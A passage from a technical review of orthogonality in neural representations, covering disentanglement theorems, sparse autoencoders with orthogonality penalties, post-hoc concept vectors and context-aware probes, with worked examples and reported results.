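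The experiments test the theorem fairly but favour the method, because the data were designed to satisfy its main assumptions. The researchers also describe an extra penalty that keeps points near the boundary in the right place. It requires some prior knowledge of the range of the factors, although they say training can succeed without it. They didn't run the flows on images because calculating the full Jacobian at every training step would have taken too much compute.

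For images, they tested the reverse change by replacing a variational autoencoder's separate noise with a more flexible distribution, which removes the pressure towards orthogonal effects. On a standard disentanglement measure that runs from 0 to 1, the average score fell from 0.53 to 0.18 on pictures of three-dimensional shapes and from 0.19 to 0.10 on simpler flat shapes. This supports their view that independence alone doesn't explain why autoencoders separate factors. But even with separate noise, the scores were low on the flat shapes and varied widely between random seeds on the three-dimensional ones.

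### Why both theorems can be true

Simon and colleagues' result is compatible with the impossibility theorem, although they present it as a challenge. The impossibility theorem covers every possible generator, while their result applies only to generators that satisfy its conditions. The hidden rotation from the earlier proof generally breaks those conditions. For example, if the original uniform factors change the image in orthogonal directions and by equal amounts, the new factors do not. Where both new factors are 0.84, they change the image in directions about 140 degrees apart, so the new description violates the conditions.

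The assumptions therefore take the place of labels. People may help satisfy them, since they often build image datasets to cover every combination of shape, colour and position.

The theorem concerns orthogonality between changes in the output, measured at every point, so it does not apply directly to orthogonal directions in a hidden layer. For example, a generator that maps the orthogonal latent axes (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) gives them effects 53 degrees apart. To apply the theorem to a residual stream, we would have to treat the activation as the output and show that the hidden factors behind the text change it in orthogonal directions everywhere. The transformers trained on five processes came close to this arrangement.

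The angle also depends on how we measure changes in the image. If pixels on the right side of the image counted double, the effects of moving and widening the bar would no longer be orthogonal. This is the same problem as choosing an inner product for word vectors.

### An orthogonality penalty that changes little

Burns, Sarna and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement without Autoencoding*, tried to separate two factors in somewhat more realistic images, made by placing handwritten digits on photographs. They trained a network to give similar vectors to two versions of an image with the same digit and background classes but different digit positions. They also split each vector in half and penalised the cosine between the halves, hoping that one would encode the digit and the other the background.

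The penalty has degenerate solutions. If the first half is (a, b, 0, 0) and the second is (0, 0, a, b), their cosine is zero, but they contain the same information. One half could also become a random vector. The researchers therefore shuffled the entries of one half before computing the cosine, which makes the penalty more likely to detect such copies.

The table shows a linear classifier's percentage accuracy in identifying the digit and the background from each half. There are ten classes of each, so chance is 10%. The first row comes from a supervised network and shows the ideal. The last row is for a different penalty, which applies to interactions between the halves in the training loss.

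| Training | Digit, first half | Digit, second half | Background, first half | Background, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | 97.3 | 11.7 | 10.1 | 64.5 |
| Orthogonality penalty | 88.0 | 82.2 | 56.9 | 60.0 |
| Interaction penalty | 74.7 | 57.5 | 42.4 | 50.9 |

With the orthogonality penalty, each half still contained most of the information about both factors. Even the slight specialisation in the table appeared in only one of five runs. The interaction penalty produced it in four of five runs but reduced accuracy. The two halves occupy different entries of the full vector, so they were orthogonal subspaces before training.

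### Three dictionaries for editing images

Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, tested what different choices of direction do to an actual picture. They convert an image into a vector with a fixed encoder, move the vector along one direction and use a diffusion model to turn the result back into an image. They take the directions from one of three "dictionaries":

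- The labelled dictionary contains orthogonal directions chosen to match known factors as closely as possible.
- The variance-based dictionary contains the principal components of the vectors.
- The sparse dictionary comes from a sparse autoencoder, whose directions need not be orthogonal and can outnumber the dimensions.

One dataset shows a square whose brightness, position and background vary. The variance-based dictionary found separate directions for the brightness of the square and of the background, but it mixed the horizontal and vertical positions, which is an example of the rotation problem in practice.

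Mixing the positions did little harm in the main application, repairing classifiers that rely on misleading cues. In the training images, the square's brightness nearly always matched the background's. Bender and colleagues retrained a classifier on edited images that broke this link. They measured the gain, which is roughly the share of the classifier's remaining error that the repair removes. In one run, it was 79.2% with the labelled dictionary and 78.2% with the variance-based one. The task concerned brightness, which both dictionaries had isolated.

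This is weaker evidence for label-free disentanglement than it seems, because the researchers had trained the encoder for this dataset on the known factors. The labels had therefore already shaped the space that the variance-based method divided. The researchers also used an unbiased classifier to identify which edits had changed only the misleading cue.

The sparse dictionary was useful when an image contained several of many possible concepts. In images showing about four of 1,000 possible numbers, turning off one coefficient removed the corresponding number and left its neighbours intact. But the encoder had again learned from the known factors, and the evidence for clean removal is a set of example images.

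Editing images also worked better than erasing a direction. Projecting out the misleading direction for a linear classifier on the encoder's vectors gave gains of 53.4% on the squares and 22.6% on celebrity photographs. Retraining on edited images gave gains of 84.7% and 70.6%. Bender and colleagues attribute the difference to redundant directions, like those that kept gender readable in BERT after erasure.

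### Subspaces that matter to a decision

Another approach ignores how the images arose and looks for the parts of an activation that a classifier uses. In *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) start with an activation a and a vector c that describes how the classifier's output responds to each entry of a. The relevance of a subspace with basis U is

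r = (Uᵀa)·(Uᵀc).

If orthogonal subspaces together fill the whole space, their relevances add up to a·c, so the split accounts for the whole decision without counting anything twice.

Their first method, principal relevant component analysis, finds the subspace with the highest average relevance. Suppose the first entry of the activation is 2 half the time and −2 the other half, the second is always 1, and the output equals the second entry. Then c = (0, 1). The first axis has the larger average square, 4 compared with 1, so principal component analysis without centring selects it. The new method selects the second axis, because its relevance is 1 and that of the first is 0.

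Chormai and colleagues tested this by covering patches of an image, starting with those ranked most important based on the chosen subspace, and measuring how quickly the evidence for the correct class disappeared. Lower scores are better. For a single direction in the image classifier VGG16, the new method scored 5.36, compared with 7.92 for the first principal component and 9.28 for a random direction.

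A second method divides the activation into several orthogonal subspaces. It favours subspaces that are each highly relevant to some images, and it balances the total relevance among them. For the class "basketball", four subspaces highlighted the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball. The method uses no labels for these parts, which people named afterwards. It does rely on a classifier trained with labels for whole images.

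With four subspaces, this method scored 2.81 on VGG16 (lower is better). Subspaces built from neurons that other researchers had matched to labelled concepts scored 3.36, and random subspaces scored 4.07. A version of the method that ignored the classifier's response scored 3.20, so using that response helped somewhat. On NFNet-F0, a newer network, both versions scored 1.96.

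## Sparse features and concept vectors forced to be orthogonal

Sparse autoencoder dictionaries usually have many more directions than the activation has dimensions, so the directions cannot all be orthogonal. Researchers have recently added penalties that push these directions closer to orthogonal, hoping that editing one feature will then not change the others. Similar penalties exist for concept vectors learned from labels.

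### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation x as a weighted sum of a few directions from its dictionary. In the TopK version, an encoder matrix E computes a score for each of d features, and the network keeps the K highest scores and sets the others to zero:

z = TopK(Ex + b_E).

The result, z, is the sparse code. The columns of a decoder matrix D are the features' directions, and the network rebuilds the activation as

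x̂ = Dz + b_D,

where b_E and b_D are learned constants. Training adjusts all of these to bring x̂ close to x. People name the features afterwards by reading the texts that activate them.

Suppose the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the encoder uses the same directions, and K is 1. For x = (3, 4), the scores are 3, 4 and 5. Keeping only the largest score gives 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), an exact reconstruction from one feature. With only the first two directions, an exact reconstruction would need two features, so the overlapping third direction makes the code sparser here.

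Training does not determine a unique dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that two autoencoders share only some of their features, and that many of the unshared ones are interpretable. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) found that small autoencoders miss features that larger ones contain, and that the larger ones' features often break down into simpler ones.

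Another problem is absorption, where a general feature stays inactive on some relevant inputs because a more specialised feature represents them. For example, an "animal" feature might stay inactive on "dog" because there is a separate "dog" feature. *OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) penalised high cosine similarity between features and reported 65% less absorption and 9% more distinct features.

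### What a push along one feature does to the others

Adding s units along one feature changes the reading along another by s times the cosine of the angle between them. If the cosine is 0.1, adding 10 units changes the other reading by 1. This unwanted change is called interference.

The Welch bound limits how far a penalty can reduce the overlap between features. For d directions in m dimensions, it implies that the squared cosines between one feature and all the others add up to at least d/m − 1, on average. *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) used 65,536 features in 2,304 dimensions, which gives a minimum of 27.4. The typical cosine is then at least 0.0205, compared with 0.0208 for random directions, so even the best possible dictionary would be hardly more orthogonal than a random one. A penalty can still help by replacing a few large overlaps with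 many small ones, which are less likely to change what the network does.

Miller and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how far an edited model's output can differ from the output of an ideal edit. The limit grows with the average squared cosine and with the square of the push. They assume that the model reads each feature along the same direction in which the decoder writes it.

That assumption often fails in trained autoencoders. In *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, Costa and Tolooshams (2026) found that features that are often active together can overlap in the decoder while the encoder reads them nearly separately. Similarly, the vector (1, −0.75) in the first section read one concept without being affected by another that overlapped with it.

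Cosines also don't measure how often two features occur together. Costa and Tolooshams therefore multiply the cosine by the share of inputs on which both features are active and by the average product of their strengths on those inputs. A pair with a cosine of 0.5 that never occurs together scores zero, while a pair with a cosine of 0.1 that occurs together on a fifth of inputs, with an average product of 50, scores 0.1 × 0.2 × 50 = 1. In autoencoders trained on a small language model, the overlap across the whole dictionary rose during training, while interference measured this way fell from its peak.

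### Fitting a language model around the features

Miller and colleagues started with an existing sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B and set K to 20. They continued its training on mathematics word problems with the loss

‖x̂ − x‖/‖x‖ + λ Σ (fᵢ·fⱼ)²,

where the sum covers pairs of decoder directions and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The full dictionary has more than two billion pairs, so each training step used 1,024 randomly chosen features. If these pointed in random directions, the sum would be about 227, and the strictest penalty, λ = 0.0001, would add about 0.02 to the loss.

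They then inserted the autoencoder after the 13th of the model's 26 layers, so that later layers received only x̂. They froze the decoder and trained both the encoder and small changes to the model's attention matrices to predict the next token. The resulting features describe this modified model, not the original Gemma.

The overlap between active features fell steadily as the penalty increased. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, did not change significantly.

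To test whether edits were more isolated, the researchers found 12 features for male first names. In 30 problems, they turned off the feature for the name in the question and added another name's feature with a strength of 200. An ideal edit would change only the name in the model's solution. The model almost always dropped the old name. It used the new one in 62.2% of cases without the penalty and 74.9% with the strictest penalty, while its answers stayed about as accurate.

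The researchers also compared the solutions before and after each swap. The table shows how much of the original text remained, in the same order, and how much the mix of active features changed.

| Penalty λ | Text preserved (higher is better) | Change in active features (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.3% | 0.222 |
| 0.000001 | 74.6% | 0.254 |
| 0.00001 | 73.0% | 0.235 |
| 0.0001 | 77.3% | 0.214 |

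The strictest penalty did slightly better than the other settings on both measures, but the two milder penalties did worse than no penalty. The researchers trained only one Gemma model for each setting, and their error bars cover variation between examples but not between training runs, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Stricter penalties also made the new name appear more often in a repeat with Llama 3.2 1B, which strengthens the main result.

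The benefit didn't extend to every kind of concept. For animals, the strictest penalty raised the rate of successful insertion from 90.6% to 93.4%. For locations, the rate fell from 60.0% to 56.4%, though solutions often don't need to mention the location. With a much weaker push of 10, the strictest penalty lowered the rate for both.

The strictest penalty also left about a third fewer features in use. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025), however, reports fewer unused features with a different penalty, which makes each feature's encoder direction orthogonal to the other features' decoder directions.

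Swapping a name is also an easy test of isolation, as Miller and colleagues acknowledge, because the name does not affect the answer. A harder test would change one quantity in a problem and check whether the model recalculates only the steps that depend on it.

### Cleaner edits without clearer meanings

In a separate test of interpretability, a language model wrote a short explanation of each feature from texts that activated it. The model was then given an explanation and five text snippets, and had to choose the snippet that matched. It chose correctly 37% to 47% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and the differences between penalties were not significant.

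This is unsurprising, since all four autoencoders started from the same trained dictionary. The features for each name kept their places in that dictionary, which suggests that the penalty mostly changed the angles between features and not which concepts activate them. Making edits more isolated is therefore different from making features easier to understand, and this experiment provides evidence only that the penalty does the first.

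### Pulling apart the vectors for neckties and moustaches

Labels tell a method which concepts to look for, but concepts that occur together still tend to get similar vectors. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, studied this in image classifiers, using photographs of celebrities labelled with 40 attributes. Their starting vector for each attribute is the difference between the average activations with and without it. They then adjust all the vectors together to minimise

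L = L_concept + α‖CCᵀ − I‖²,

where the rows of C are the concept vectors. L_concept measures how well the vectors account for the activations, and the other term penalises overlaps. The network's own weights do not change.

Suppose a network represents neckties along (1, 0) and moustaches along (0, 1), each attribute appears in half the images, and their correlation is 0.5. For each attribute, subtracting the average representation of images without it from the average of images with it gives vectors along (1, 0.5) for neckties and (0.5, 1) for moustaches, which have a cosine similarity of 0.8. Rotating these vectors apart by equal amounts until they are perpendicular recovers the original directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Here the orthogonality penalty removes an overlap that came from the choice of photographs.

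Now suppose the attributes are uncorrelated but the network represents them along (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The same procedure turns the necktie vector into (0.95, −0.32). Adding this vector increases necktie by 1.19 units and reduces moustache by 0.40 units along the network's own directions, so the penalty has created the kind of side effect it was meant to prevent. The cosine between the starting vectors does not show which of these situations applies.

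On the celebrity photographs, the method made the vectors almost perfectly orthogonal. On average, they still separated images with each attribute from images without it nearly as well as before. Separation improved most for "Pale Skin" and declined most for "Young". When α was too large, average performance dropped sharply.

Some of these attributes should probably not be orthogonal. For instance, the list includes both "No Beard" and "Goatee", which contradict each other. With orthogonal vectors, adding a goatee would leave the reading for "No Beard" unchanged.

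The edits look cleaner in the published examples. Adding the original necktie vector to a face also added a moustache or glasses, while the orthogonal vector added only the tie. These few chosen images illustrate the benefit but don't measure how large it is.

A second experiment measured side effects more directly. The researchers stamped a date on 40% of images of people with blond hair and 0.5% of the others, so that a classifier would learn to use the stamp as a shortcut. They added a white box to 50% of the stamped images and 10% of the rest. Removing the original vector for the stamp made the classifier only slightly less dependent on the stamp and clearly reduced accuracy on normal images. Removing the orthogonal vector worked well on both stamped and normal images. In this experiment, the penalty gave 100 times more weight to selected pairs of concepts, so the researchers had to specify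 which concepts to separate most strongly.

### A shared direction with a part for each setting

A concept may also have a different direction in different settings, such as plain requests and requests disguised as role-play. Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, introduce Context-Aided Representation Extraction (CARE), which learns one direction common to all settings and an orthogonal part for each setting. For an activation h from setting z, the combined reading is

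w₀·h + w_z·h + b,

where w₀ is the shared direction, w_z is the part specific to the setting, and b is a constant. Training uses labels for both the concept and the setting. If the setting is unknown, one can use w₀ alone.

The shared and setting-specific vectors are orthogonal and both have length one, so their sum always lies 45 degrees from the shared direction. This is a stronger restriction than orthogonality alone. Even if two settings represent the concept identically, the method adds a setting-specific vector equal in length to the shared one.

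The main test reversed a correlation found in the training data. In one task, the model had to represent whether a subject was singular or plural. In training, 95% of singular subjects appeared in simple phrases and 95% of plural subjects appeared in phrases with a relative clause. In the reversed test, both figures were 5%, so a probe that had learned only the type of phrase would be wrong about 95% of the time. Another task used the same design for harmless and harmful requests, with plain and disguised wording in place of the two phrase types.

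The table shows results on the reversed tests. The first number is the probe's accuracy in percent. The second measures an edit meant to reverse the model's behaviour, and a value below 1 means the edit succeeds on average. The two-stage method also has a shared direction and orthogonal parts, but it learns the shared direction first, by ordinary logistic regression.

| Model and concept | Difference in averages | Two-stage method | CARE, shared | CARE, combined |
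|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, number | 6.0 / 0.31 | 11.0 / 26.9 | 84.5 / 11.2 | 85.9 / 3.71 |
| Ministral, number | 6.0 / 0.27 | 6.1 / 57.6 | 79.4 / 0.17 | 6.1 / 0.48 |
| Gemma, harmful requests | 44.0 / 0.044 | 23.6 / 1.41 | 81.5 / 0.010 | 43.4 / 0.006 |
| Qwen2.5, harmful requests | 24.0 / 3.45 | 17.4 / 3.99 | 44.5 / 9.10 | 42.0 / 2.45 |

The two-stage method uses the same kind of orthogonal split and does far worse, so orthogonality cannot explain CARE's accuracy. One of the two versions of CARE was the most accurate probe in 28 of the 30 combinations of task, model, layer and test, but produced the strongest edit in only 19. The simple difference in averages produced the strongest edit in the other 11. In the GPT-2 row, CARE detected the concept well but failed to reverse the model's behaviour, while the difference in averages reversed the behaviour but detected the concept poorly.

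The combined version can also lose the shared direction's gains. Its accuracy on Ministral is 6.1%, as would be expected if the probe recognised only the type of phrase. A likely reason is that each setting-specific part can act as a constant that favours whichever label was common in that setting during training.

The shared direction transferred well to WildGuard, a separate collection of safe and unsafe prompts, reaching 79.7% accuracy compared with 66.5% for the best competing method. The combined version reached only 64.7% but gave a slightly stronger edit.

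Karlekar and colleagues tested CARE by randomly changing up to half of the setting labels in the grammatical task. Because there are only two settings, the labels carry no information about the true setting when 50% are changed. Yet the shared direction's accuracy on Ministral stayed between 72.4% and 77.4%, compared with 77.6% for correct labels and 7.2% for ordinary logistic regression. The researchers take this as evidence that CARE is robust, but it also implies that much of CARE's advantage in this task comes from something other than knowing the settings, perhaps the fixed length of the vectors.

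### When overlaps are useful

Overlaps between correlated features can help a network. If two words always appear together, a network can store both along the same direction, each with length 0.71. Each word then contributes 0.5 to its own reconstruction and 0.5 to the other's, so both are reconstructed at full strength. Orthogonal directions would need two dimensions and twice the total squared length.

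In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found this kind of sharing in autoencoders trained to compress lists of the words in Wikipedia passages. "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas", and the months formed a circle because neighbouring months tend to occur in the same passages. In a smaller experiment with 12 features correlated in a circle, the circle disappeared once the network had enough dimensions to make the features orthogonal. In a network with too few dimensions for that, forcing correlated features to be orthogonal would remove an overlap that helps the network.

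Some concepts also need more than one dimension. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a feature as irreducible if no rotation splits it into parts that are independent or that never occur together. The paper reports that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicated that the models use such circles to calculate with days and months.

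A sparse autoencoder tends to cover a circle with many overlapping directions, because using one nearby direction is sparser than combining two axes. If seven directions, one for each day of the week, are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbouring days have a cosine similarity of 0.62. An orthogonality penalty would push these directions apart, and making them all orthogonal would take seven dimensions instead of two. Monday would then be no closer to Tuesday than to Friday, so the angles would no longer show the order of the week.

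Engels and colleagues instead group features that have high cosine similarity to each other and treat each group as one subspace. Directions within a group may overlap, while different groups are nearly orthogonal. Huang and Hahn's blocks follow the same principle, and the mixture of local regions tested on RAVEL can also use several directions for one concept.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) makes orthogonality depend on which features are already in use, for concepts arranged in a hierarchy. Its autoencoder selects one feature, subtracts that feature's contribution from the activation, and then selects the next feature to explain the remainder. The remainder after each step is orthogonal to the feature just selected, but directions in the dictionary can still overlap.
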